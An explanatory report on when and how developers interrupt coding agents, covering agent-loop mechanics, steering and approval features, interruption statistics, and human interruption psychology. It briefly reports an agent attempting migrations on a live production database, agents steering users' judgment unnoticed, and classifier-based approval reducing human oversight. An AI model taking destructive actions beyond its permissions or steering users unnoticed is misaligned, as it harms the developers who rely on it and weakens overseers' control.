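# When and how to interrupt a working coding agent: what research on interruptions implies

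## What happens when a person interrupts a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test, and then using the result to choose the next. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent may then work on it for minutes or hours. The developer remains responsible for the result, and so has to decide when to step in and whether to stop the agent, correct it, answer its question or review its work.

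Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied interruptions for decades, but the one interrupted has almost always been a person. A developer can interrupt a coding agent by stopping it or sending it a message mid-task, and the agent can interrupt the developer by asking for permission or an answer. Findings about people should apply fairly directly to the developer. Whether they also apply to the agent needs to be tested, and the tests have to be based on how an agent works.

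### The agent's loop

Suppose a web shop stores its dates in local time, and a developer asks an agent to move them all to UTC, the worldwide reference time, which has no daylight saving. The job needs edits across the repository (the project's collection of code), test runs, and a database migration, meaning a script that rewrites the dates already in the shop's database. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex would go about it, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same steps for Claude Code:

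1. The harness, which is the program around the model, puts together a prompt. It holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and the record of everything done so far. This text is the model's context.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a message for the developer or a tool call, for example a request to search the repository for every use of a date function.
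3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission rules. It may let the call through, refuse it or ask the developer.
4. If the call passes, the harness runs it.
5. The harness adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole thing to the model again.
6. The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

Bolin calls everything from the developer's message to that closing message one turn, and says a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, but from here on this report uses Bolin's meaning. A run is the agent's whole sequence of actions on one task, over one or more turns.

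The model never changes files itself. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, according to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*. The model also takes in new text only when the harness sends it a new request, so it is idle while a ten-minute test suite runs. Whatever a developer types therefore has to wait until the current action finishes, unless the harness interrupts that action.

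### From the person to the agent

About halfway through the UTC job, the developer remembers that invoices must stay in local time. By now the agent has changed the shared date functions, which the invoice code also calls, and has started the test suite. It has written the migration but not run it.

An intervention is anything the developer does at this point to change the run. The bluntest kind is a hard stop, which halts the agent at once, even in the middle of an action. In Claude Code, the developer presses Esc, and the harness cancels the running tool call and waits for instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Cancelling a test run is harmless, but cancelling a migration might leave some tables in UTC and others in local time, unless the script applies all its changes or none.

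A queued message is less disruptive because the harness holds the developer's text until the next gap between actions and delivers it without ending the turn. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for programmers who build on GitHub's Copilot agent, explains the mechanism. The harness puts the message in a queue and adds it to the conversation as a new user message just before its next request to the model. If the model has already committed to a tool call, that call completes first. If the turn ends before the message is added, the harness moves it to the front of the queue for the next turn.

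"Immediate" delivery means delivery before the model's next step, so the agent may complete one more action before the message arrives. If the agent has just issued the command to run the migration, the message "invoices stay in local time" arrives after the invoices have changed. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, which covers the same feature for programs built on the GPT-6 models, says that a notice that the system has accepted a message means only that the message is in the queue. It also says that steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started, and that if the model is waiting for a tool result or an approval, the message waits too.

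What each key does varies by product. The table draws on Anthropic's *Interactive mode* for Claude Code, Cursor's documentation for its agent, and Vaughan's guide *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026) for the terminal version of Codex.

| Product | The user presses | What happens to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Enter | The model reads it when the running tool calls finish, in the same turn |
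| Claude Code | Ctrl+Enter | It goes out at once; running shell commands move to the background, while work that cannot move there stops |
| Claude Code | Esc | The turn stops, and messages already in the queue go out next |
| Codex, terminal | Enter | It enters the current turn |
| Codex, terminal | Tab | It waits for the next turn |
| Cursor, editor | Enter | It waits until the agent finishes the current task |
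| Cursor, editor | Ctrl+Enter or Cmd+Enter | It goes out at once, attached to the latest tool results |
| Cursor, web | "Send now", or Enter twice | The model reads it at the agent's next tool call |
| Cursor, terminal | Enter | It enters the run at a "safe boundary"; a second Enter interrupts the turn |

"Queue" means different things in different tools. Claude Code usually delivers a queued message to the model within the current turn, while Cursor's editor holds it until the task ends. A developer who typed the invoice correction in Cursor and pressed Enter would therefore see it delivered after the migration.

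The rules also change quickly. Pressing Enter in Codex while a task was running used to hold the message. A code change preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex project, made Enter send the message immediately and Tab hold it. Cursor's terminal version once treated any follow-up as a new turn. In *Conversation has no steering only interrupt*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that an agent doing A dropped it and did B when told to "do B too". A reply called this a known limitation. The results of any experiment on interrupting an agent therefore depend partly on the harness and its version.

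The developer can also intervene without sending a message, by editing the invoice files while the agent works. The model's context still holds the old text of any file it has read. Anthropic explains that Claude Code adds a note to the context when such a file changes on disk. Without that note, the model would keep working from the old text until it read the file again.

Finally, the developer can roll the work back. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, and pressing Esc twice returns to an earlier state. Cursor takes similar snapshots, which it calls checkpoints. Both tools' snapshots cover only files, so once the migration has changed the shop's database, a rollback undoes only part of the work. Restoring a checkpoint in Cursor also leaves the conversation unchanged, so the model's context still describes edits that are no longer in the files.

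### From the agent to the person

An approval prompt, which appears at step 3 of the loop, lets the developer allow or refuse one action before the harness carries it out. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes how the Codex harness sends the request to the developer's screen and pauses the turn until the developer answers "allow" or "deny". A refusal does not have to end the run. In Claude Code, the model receives the rejection in place of the tool's output, and Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries another approach or tells the user that it cannot proceed.

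How often this happens depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. Recent versions start most interactive sessions in "auto" mode instead, where a second model, the classifier, judges each risky action in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks most shell commands but not file edits inside the project. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer path, and the harness brings in the human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic built auto mode partly in response to its own incidents, including one in which an agent attempted migrations on a live production database. The classifier reads the user's messages as well as the agent's tool calls, so a correction about invoices ought to influence both models.

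A clarification question is one that the agent stops to ask because the task or the developer's wishes are unclear. Bolin points out that the model may end a turn with a follow-up question instead of a report of finished work. Claude Code also gives the model a tool for asking the user a question mid-turn. Cursor's agent can ask without stopping. It keeps reading files, making edits and running commands while the question waits, and takes in the answer when it arrives. This reduces idle time, but some of the work done in the meantime may rest on a wrong guess.

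### The timeline of an interruption

*Task Interruptions*, a review by Trafton and Monk of research on people, gives the standard division of an interruption into stages. A person is working on a first task when an alert arrives, such as a ringing phone or a colleague at the door. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the moment the person leaves the first task. The person then works on the second task. The resumption lag runs from the end of the second task to the first action back on the original one, and during it the person has to work out what they were doing and what to do next.

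All of this applies to a developer who gets an approval prompt. Suppose the developer is reviewing a colleague's code when the agent asks to run the migration. They read to the end of the function (interruption lag), study the migration script and decide (second task), then return to the review and find their place (resumption lag). Anything in view that reminds them where they were is a resumption cue. Trafton and Monk describe office workers who looked back at the screen after a visitor left and could tell roughly what they had been working on.

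The agent's run corresponds to the first task, but the other stages fit less well. The model gets no sign that a message is waiting in the harness, so the waiting message only resembles an alert, and the delay before delivery only resembles an interruption lag. A person who hears a knock can finish a sentence or make a mental note of the next step, but the model can't prepare this way because the interruption has already happened by the time the message is in its context.

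Often there is no second task either. The invoice message changes the current task, whereas "also fix the typo in the page footer" would add a second one. Trafton and Monk allow for both kinds of interruption, but in one experiment they review, Oulasvirta and Saariluoma interrupted people's reading with multiplication problems. Those are very different from a correction to the text being read, which is a reason to be careful about applying such results to an agent, even before considering how a model differs from a human mind.

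Resumption lag can be measured in a coding agent as the time, or the number of tool calls, before its first action back on the original task. The cause can't be quite the same as in people, though, because a person's memory of a suspended goal fades with time away. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, and Bolin explains that OpenAI designed those requests to be stateless, so that nothing has to persist on the server between them. The model therefore reads the same text whether an answer arrives after a second or an hour, provided that nobody has changed the files in the meantime. An agent loses information when the context grows too long and the harness replaces it with a summary. In Claude Code, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point. These facts don't settle how models react to a message in the middle of a run, which has to be tested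 by experiment.

### The developer's options

With the tests still running and the migration next, the developer who has just remembered the invoices can:

- press the stop key, cut the tests short and then explain about the invoices;
- send the correction for delivery at the next gap, and let the agent carry on;
- hold the correction until the turn ends, and then have the agent put the invoices back to local time;
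- wait for the approval prompt before the migration, if the settings produce one, and refuse it;
- edit the invoice code by hand while the agent works on the rest;
- roll the files back to a checkpoint and start again with a fuller instruction;
- ask first how far the changes have got, for instance in one of Cursor's side chats, which can draw on the main conversation without interrupting it;
- let the run finish and look at the invoices in the final review.

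## How often do people interrupt coding agents, and why?

Developers let most turns run to the end. In two large sets of usage records, one from Anthropic and one from open-source developers, users interrupted between 4.5% and about 9% of turns. The two sets differ on how often the agent stops to ask the user something.

### Claude Code users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. The median turn, including those that users interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell somewhat. It did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that the rise came not only from better models but also from users trusting the agent with bigger jobs.

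Company telemetry from spring 2026 shows a similar distribution. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median run time of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Some of that time is spent waiting. For example, one agent ran for over three hours because an automated build-and-test process had not finished.

New users of Claude Code, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Use of full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission, also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are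 fair, since the rate nearly doubles but the difference is four percentage points. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts a typical session at about four turns, so a new user would interrupt about once in five sessions and an experienced one about once in three.

It is less clear that experience makes people quicker to step in. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action, so new users could refuse an action at the approval prompt instead of interrupting. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also bring harder tasks. The length of the turn matters too. Anthropic's later study found that each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when they seemed to be an expert. If long-time users are also the experts, which neither study tested, then both groups interrupt at a similar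 rate per action, about once in 100 actions for new users and once in 130 for experienced ones.

The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

### The reasons

Anthropic had Claude analyze 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, along with the surrounding sessions, and group the reasons turns stopped early.

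| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
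| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The reasons listed for users add up to 68%, so almost a third of their interruptions had some other cause. The example of the developer who forgot to mention the invoices belongs in the top row, because the agent lacked a fact the developer already knew. In a transcript, though, a forgotten requirement looks much like a new one, so the 32% and 5% categories are probably hard to tell apart.

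Many of these interruptions were not complaints about the agent's work. In 14% of them, people had enough help or wanted to run the next step themselves. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents go wrong. Different reasons also call for different interventions. Users can often supply missing context in a queued message while the agent keeps working, but a hanging agent needs a hard stop.

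Only 13% of the stops Claude initiated were about an unclear request. In many of the others, Claude needed something it could not get itself, such as a password or the result of a test on the user's machine.

Claude assigned all these labels. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check them, and when a user presses Esc and types nothing, there is little evidence of why.

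### Open-source developers

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of coding-agent sessions. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that logs their sessions and links them to commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from public GitHub repositories. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code.

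Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In one example, a developer asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes), but it began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Users objected after a turn ended far more often than they interrupted one. Baumann and colleagues count a prompt as pushback if it corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that the result is broken. By this definition, users pushed back on 45.7% of all turns and 74% of turns involving user interface work. Interruptions and pushback together accounted for about half of all turns.

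Pushback is thus ten times as common as interruption, but this doesn't show that waiting is better. The median Claude Code turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds, so developers who waited usually lost very little time. They can lose far more in a long job like the UTC one.

The 45.7% figure is also rough. A small language model labeled the prompts, and in a test on 100 prompts that people had labeled, it was right 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback at all. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 94%. The team also told the model to count changes of mind as corrections, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so some pushback followed work that matched the original request. But silently deleting the agent's code didn't count as pushback, and only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions ended up in a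 commit.

### Does the agent or the user stop the work more often?

In Anthropic's data, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The gap widened as tasks got harder, and Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find the opposite in their Claude Code sessions. The agent asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written.

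The two studies report similar rates of interruption. Their results differ mostly in how often the agent asked questions, because if Claude asked more often than Anthropic's users interrupted, it must have asked in well over 3% of turns.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a question. Claude can ask through its question tool or in the message that ends a turn. Baumann and colleagues use the tool to illustrate clarification, and their data contain 8,601 calls to it, just under 4 for every 100 prompts. That is close to their 3%, which would make sense if they counted mainly tool calls. Anthropic's list of reasons is much wider and includes requests for passwords, test results and approval, many of which an agent would make in ordinary text.

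Plan approvals also make interruptions harder to count. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent presents a plan and waits for the user to accept it. Presenting a plan was the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, though it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. SWE-chat counts these turns as user interruptions, even though the agent had already paused to ask for approval. Roughly calculated, counting them as agent stops instead would lower interruptions from 4.5% of turns to about 3.8% and raise agent stops from about 3.1% to about 3.8%, which could erase the gap between the two in this dataset.

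Differences between the users explain less. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. If they resemble Anthropic's experienced users, they should interrupt about 9% of turns, but their rate is close to that of Anthropic's beginners. The dataset also leaves out sessions where developers abandoned the agent's work without committing anything, and those may well have had more interruptions than usual.

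The mix of tasks could matter more. Baumann and colleagues report that agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the prompt called for writing code, and in 2.7% when it called for explaining or testing code. A dataset with more requests for new code would therefore contain more questions even if the agent behaved the same way on each kind of task.

Dates are a weak explanation. The two studies overlap in early 2026, and the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September.

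Using a model as the classifier is harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. A model that reads whole transcripts can recognize a question in any wording, but it may also count a polite "shall I run the tests next?" as a request for guidance. Because the SWE-chat transcripts are public, someone could label them with Anthropic's categories and see how much disagreement remains. Until then, the claim that agents stop themselves more often than users stop them depends on a broad definition of stopping.

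### After automatic approval became the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a classifier now handles most approvals. Many users had already stopped reading approval prompts or had turned them off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions in June started with permission checks bypassed, and users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

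If experienced users interrupt more because they no longer approve each action, then newcomers who start in auto mode should interrupt more than earlier newcomers did. The announcement includes no interruption rate that would test this. The SWE-chat data run into September and show no marked change, but they cover only a few weeks under the new default, and developers who had already chosen their own default kept it.

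Developers may also be watching less. Jellyfish Research found that in 83% of the very longest turns, a person was active for at most 30% of the time, though its telemetry cannot distinguish an interruption from a message that adds context. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. It also estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A low interruption rate could therefore mean either that the agents are doing well or that nobody is watching them.

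### Did the interruptions help?

Usage records can't show whether an interruption was needed, because they cover only what happened in each run. When a developer stops an agent and the job then ends well, nobody knows whether the agent would have corrected itself a minute later.

Comparing interrupted sessions with the rest doesn't solve the problem, since people interrupt when they think something is going wrong. In the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, Baumann and colleagues often found that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. But the model that rated the sessions had instructions to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign and to weigh the ending heavily, so interrupted sessions scored low partly because of those instructions.

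The trend inside Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. Its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, and over the same period Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as people granting more autonomy and getting better results. But better models could have produced both changes, and the figures don't show whether any of the remaining interventions did harm.

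The two studies also include little about timing. The cluster of interruptions at the end of planning suggests that some users step in before the agent has changed any code, when changing direction wastes the least work. Neither study reports whether the other interruptions came between two pieces of work or in the middle of an edit, or whether the same message would have helped more if sent earlier.

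A user's silence also doesn't mean that they have checked the work and agree with it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyze data with a coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These were judgment calls with no correct answer, so the result may not apply to clear errors such as a failing test or a corrupted invoice. But it suggests that an agent can steer people without their noticing, and when this happens, the turn looks the same in the logs as one the user checked and approved.

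## Why does an interruption cost a person time and errors?

A developer who breaks off to answer an agent needs time to find their place in their own work again, and sometimes goes back to the wrong place. Psychologists explain most of this by what happens to memory during the interruption. Their experiments used puzzles, a simulated video recorder and a tank-battle game rather than software work.

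### Memory for goals

Most of these experiments test a theory that Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, built on ACT-R, a computational model of human thinking. A goal here is an intention to do something, such as "check whether this function accepts an empty date". The theory treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with each other. Earlier models often kept goals in a stack, as computer programs do. Finishing the top goal made the one below it available again, intact, so a person with such a memory would never lose their place.

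Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at a given moment directs what the person does. For a goal that someone has retrieved n times in the T seconds since forming it,

activation = ln(n/√T)

Every retrieval raises the level, and time without one lowers it. Activation also fluctuates at random, so a slightly weaker goal sometimes wins.

Suppose a developer has spent 36 seconds reviewing a colleague's function and has recalled the review goal nine times. That goal's activation is ln(9/√36), or 0.41. The agent then asks to run the migration. The developer reads the script for 28 seconds, recalling this new goal nine times too, and clicks "allow". The review goal is now 64 seconds old and its activation has dropped to ln(9/√64), or 0.12, while the migration goal's is ln(9/√28), or 0.53, so the migration is still uppermost in the developer's mind even though it needs no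 more attention. If the developer simply waits, both goals fade and the gap narrows, but the review goal never overtakes the migration goal by itself.

A cue is anything the person has linked to a goal, such as a highlighted line or a related thought. Noticing the cue adds activation to that goal, and in this example it must add more than 0.41 to close the gap. The link forms only if the person had the cue and the goal in mind at the same time, so a highlighted line helps a returning developer only if they were also looking at it before leaving. A cue also works better when it is linked to few other goals.

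Rehearsal helps too. By the same formula, five extra retrievals just before leaving would have kept the review goal slightly ahead. These would take half a second in Altmann and Trafton's simulation, which allows one retrieval every tenth of a second. But a goal strong enough to last through the interruption also interferes with the second task, so people can't strengthen every goal this way. Altmann and Trafton therefore expect a suspended goal to need a cue.

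The formula is simplified by assuming evenly spaced retrievals, but an interruption breaks up the spacing. The full formula takes the logarithm of the sum of 1/√t over all retrievals, where t is the number of seconds since each retrieval. With nine evenly spaced retrievals in each period, the gap in the example is about 0.70 instead of 0.41. The developer would need eight extra retrievals instead of five, which is still less than a second of rehearsal.

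### Length and demand

If unused goals fade, longer interruptions should hurt performance more, but for years experiments did not show this. In 1989 Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds in one experiment and for almost three minutes in another, and neither interruption hurt performance afterwards. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) gives two likely reasons. Researchers had often measured performance on the whole task, where a second lost on resuming is hard to detect. They had also used interruptions so long that the goal had faded about as far as it would.

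Monk and colleagues measured the resumption lag directly. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to following a moving airplane with the mouse. The first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, against 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work. A second experiment varied the interruption from 3 to 58 seconds, and this curve fitted the averages almost perfectly:

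resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189 × ln(interruption in seconds)

That gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Each doubling of the interruption adds about 0.13 seconds, and the curve begins to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) had already found that people took longer to resume a puzzle called the Tower of London after an 18-second interruption than after a 6-second one.

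Students also made more errors after longer interruptions. Their first click departed from their usual order 2% of the time after the shortest interruptions and 10% of the time after the two longest.

These costs seem trivial compared with a working day, but the task was easy to resume. The computer put the cursor back where it had been, and the recorder's buttons showed which setting the student had been changing. Monk and colleagues also caution that their results don't cover interruptions longer than a minute. A fifteen-minute interruption in the middle of a code review is far longer than any they tested.

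What the person does during the interruption also matters. A third experiment compared an empty wait, the airplane task and a demanding memory test. Students resumed more slowly after more demanding interruptions, and this effect depended on the length of the interruption, as one would expect if people use easy interruptions to rehearse. Students also resumed with the wrong action 5% to 7% of the time after the memory test, compared with 1% to 3% after the other two.

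An approval prompt can be demanding, as when a developer has to work out whether a migration script is safe, or undemanding, as when they click "allow" without reading it. The prompts that disturb a developer's own work least are therefore likely to get the least scrutiny.

### Interruptions of a few seconds

Even an interruption as short as a click may cause delay or errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small decisions whose order spelled the word UNRAVEL. In the U step, for example, students said whether a character was underlined or italic, and in the R step, whether a character was red or yellow. About every six steps, the computer interrupted them to make them type a short code. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so students had to remember their place.

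| Interruption | Wrong step, first step afterwards | Wrong step, later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four characters, 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two characters, 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The students hardly slowed down after an interruption. Their first step took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruption, and there was no measurable delay after the shorter one. They sometimes did the wrong step, but they made no more mistakes within a step than usual. After the longer interruption, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, whereas skipping was more common in uninterrupted work.

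Altmann and colleagues note that fading alone can't explain the effect of the shorter interruption, because it lasted no longer than an ordinary step. They suggest that while a person attends to one step, activation spreads from it to the next, and that looking away even briefly stops this spread.

Earlier experiments had mostly found the reverse, that people resumed more slowly but made no extra errors. Altmann and colleagues think the display may explain the difference. Many of the earlier tasks left more information on screen, so people could take a moment to work out where they were, whereas the UNRAVEL screen gave no clues to their place. A developer comparing two long files by eye, or going through a release checklist without ticking off items, is in much the same position as these students.

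Each interruption adds a small risk, between two and four extra wrong steps per hundred interruptions. If the rate were the same for a developer who answers 50 prompts a day in the middle of such work, the developer would make one or two extra wrong steps a day, and how much they mattered would depend on the steps.

### Two other explanations

Some researchers doubt that fading is the main problem. Trafton and Monk review the theory of long-term working memory, which holds that people who know a subject well can store what they are working on in long-term memory within seconds, where it survives an interruption. An experiment by Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, which interrupted readers with multiplication problems, supports this. The interruptions harmed readers' memory for the text only when they had too little time to take in each sentence. On this account, the damage comes from interrupting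 people before they have taken something in.

Monk and colleagues found that the length of an interruption mattered, which it wouldn't if having the information in long-term memory were enough. Both this result and Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's can hold for the same person, because the two groups measured different things. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma tested what people remembered of a text, while Monk and colleagues timed the next click. A developer may remember very well what a module does and still not know which of its functions they have already checked.

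The other explanation is a bottleneck. In *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*, Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst (2009) argue that people can pursue several goals at once but can hold the working details (the "problem representation") of only one task at a time. If a second task also needs a problem representation, the person has to store the first one in memory and retrieve it later. Borst and Taatgen tested this by having people alternate between subtraction and typing text. The two tasks interfered with each other most when both required people to keep something in mind between turns, which we would have no reason to expect from fading alone.

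The bottleneck can't explain everything either. According to Salvucci and colleagues, some tasks, such as following a moving target, need no problem representation. If the bottleneck were the only cause, the details of the main task should stay in place during such an interruption, however long it lasts. But in Monk and colleagues' experiments, people took longer to resume the longer the airplane task went on. Salvucci and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with Altmann and Trafton's theory, using rehearsal to link them. In their simulation of a five-second interruption, a person with nothing else to do rehearsed 24 times and then recovered the details in 47 milliseconds, while recovery after only two rehearsals took 707 milliseconds.

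The combined theory fits the evidence best, though it has enough adjustable parts to fit many different results. It also suggests why the subject of an interruption matters. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz sent people instant messages during a web search, and those who got messages about the search returned to it faster than those who got unrelated ones. Salvucci and colleagues explain this by activation spreading between related memories. A question from an agent about the code a developer is currently reading should therefore disrupt the developer less than one about another project.

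### Warnings and cues

A person who knows that an interruption is coming can prepare for it. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They planned tank missions on a computer, and ten times per 20-minute session the screen switched to a second task, classifying aircraft and missile sites, for about 30 seconds. Before each switch, eight participants saw a flashing pair of eyes and then had eight seconds when they could look at the frozen screen but not act. The other nine got no warning. All 17 thought aloud so the researchers could hear them prepare.

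Participants who got a warning prepared for 13.5 of the 30 interruptions on average, and those who didn't prepared for 3.1. Of the preparations, 62% were about what to do next and the rest were about what had just happened. In 79% of them, the participant referred to something visible on the screen. Preparing helped in the first session, when people with a warning resumed about four seconds faster. But the warning took eight seconds, so they lost time overall. Trafton and colleagues think one or two seconds would have been enough, which agrees with the arithmetic above, but they did not test a shorter warning.

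In the second and third sessions the warning made no reliable difference, because the people without one had caught up, apparently by learning how to resume. In a later experiment by Cades, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, interruptions became less disruptive for people who practiced being interrupted, but not for people who practiced only the main task. Developers who have answered approval prompts for months have had this practice, so an experiment on newcomers could make a warning look more useful than it would be to these developers.

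A developer also has more control than these participants did. An approval prompt usually waits, so the developer can finish the line and note what comes next before opening it, though the agent sits idle in the meantime. *Tasks Interrupted* found that when people expected time pressure on returning to their first task, part of their attention stayed on it and they did worse on the interrupting task. A "ready-to-resume" plan reduced this effect. A short note about the code review might therefore also help the developer make a better decision about the migration, which is the interrupting task here.

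Cues on the screen help if people notice them. In experiments that Trafton and Monk review, a cursor at the place of the last action was no better than no cue, while a large red arrow pointing to that place sped up resumption. As with the warning, the benefit was much smaller by the third session. Visibility seems to matter in everyday computer use too. Salvucci and colleagues cite observations by Iqbal and Horvitz that people took longer to return to a window when less than a quarter of it was showing than when more than three quarters was. The visible window may have reminded them to return, but people may also leave a window uncovered because they mean to return to it soon.

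### Interruptions at work

Interruptions are much messier in field studies than in the laboratory. González and Mark shadowed office workers and found that the workers switched tasks about every three minutes. Trafton and Monk cite related work by Mark and colleagues, in which people returned to an interrupted task on the same day about 77% of the time. They left the rest until at least the next day or, in some cases, never went back.

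The figure of 23 minutes to recover from an interruption, which popular articles often quote and usually credit to Mark, makes more sense as the time until people return to the task, including everything they do in between. Someone who takes a phone call, answers two emails and then reopens a report may have been away for 23 minutes, but the resumption lag starts only when the other work ends. A developer who wants to know how much time an agent's question takes needs both the time away and the resumption lag, because an interruption can lead to a long absence even if picking the work up again is quick.

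The same confusion can arise with research on programmers. In *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering*, Shakeri Hossein Abad, Ruhe and Bauer (2017) analyzed 5,076 recorded tasks of 19 developers at a Canadian software company. They measured the resumption lag in days, from when a developer left a task to when they resumed it. By this and related measures, self-interruptions were more disruptive than external ones, although developers in an accompanying survey disagreed. But a developer may put a task aside for a week because it is blocked or has become less urgent, and the delay is then weak evidence about memory. The finding is still relevant to people who run agents, because someone who keeps checking on a run is interrupting themselves.

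Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues also summarize a study by Parnin and Rugaber, who surveyed programmers and analyzed the records of 86 of them. Programmers resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks in under a minute, whereas people in the video-recorder experiment took a second or two. The slower return fits with how little of a programmer's plan is visible in the code. Among possible aids, the programmers preferred automatically generated links to recently used code, reminders tied to a context, short notes on a task and saved snapshots of it, though people don't always prefer what helps them most.

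Interruptions do little harm to some kinds of work. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people while they gathered information for a choice did not harm the outcome overall. In experiments by Speier and colleagues, interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and harmed those on complex ones. So answering an agent may not hurt the work of a developer sorting routine bug reports, but it probably will hurt the work of one tracing a fault through several files.

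### Coming back to an agent

A developer who starts the UTC job and turns to other work has two tasks to resume, their own work and supervising the run. Their own work is where they left it, but the agent has continued the run. The developer may have left it searching for date functions and come back to find 30 edited files and a migration waiting for approval. Even if they remember the earlier state well, they don't know what has happened since, and their memory can mislead them if the plan has changed. They also can't retrieve the agent's edits from long-term working memory, because they never took them in.

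A developer returning to an agent needs both a reminder and an update, which are hard to combine in one piece of text. Under Altmann and Trafton's theory, a cue works because the person linked it to the goal before leaving. A summary that the agent has just written can tell the developer what changed, but most of it is new to them, so it can't bring back what they had in mind. Their own last instruction can help them remember. If they wrote "move all dates to UTC, but check with me before touching the database", rereading that should also remind them why they wrote it. It may also keep them from sending a correction that the agent already has, a mistake like that of the students in the UNRAVEL experiment, who tended to repeat their last step.

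Many tools show a timer while the agent works. In *Counting the Wait*, Tan and Nov (2026) tested whether a timer affects how people perform after the wait. They had 425 people answer counting questions about pictures of colored shapes, with a wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through. During the wait, participants saw the time elapsed, the time remaining or no time. Seeing the time remaining frustrated them more than seeing the time elapsed, but it made the wait feel shorter than seeing no time. The display made no significant difference to how well they did on the second half.

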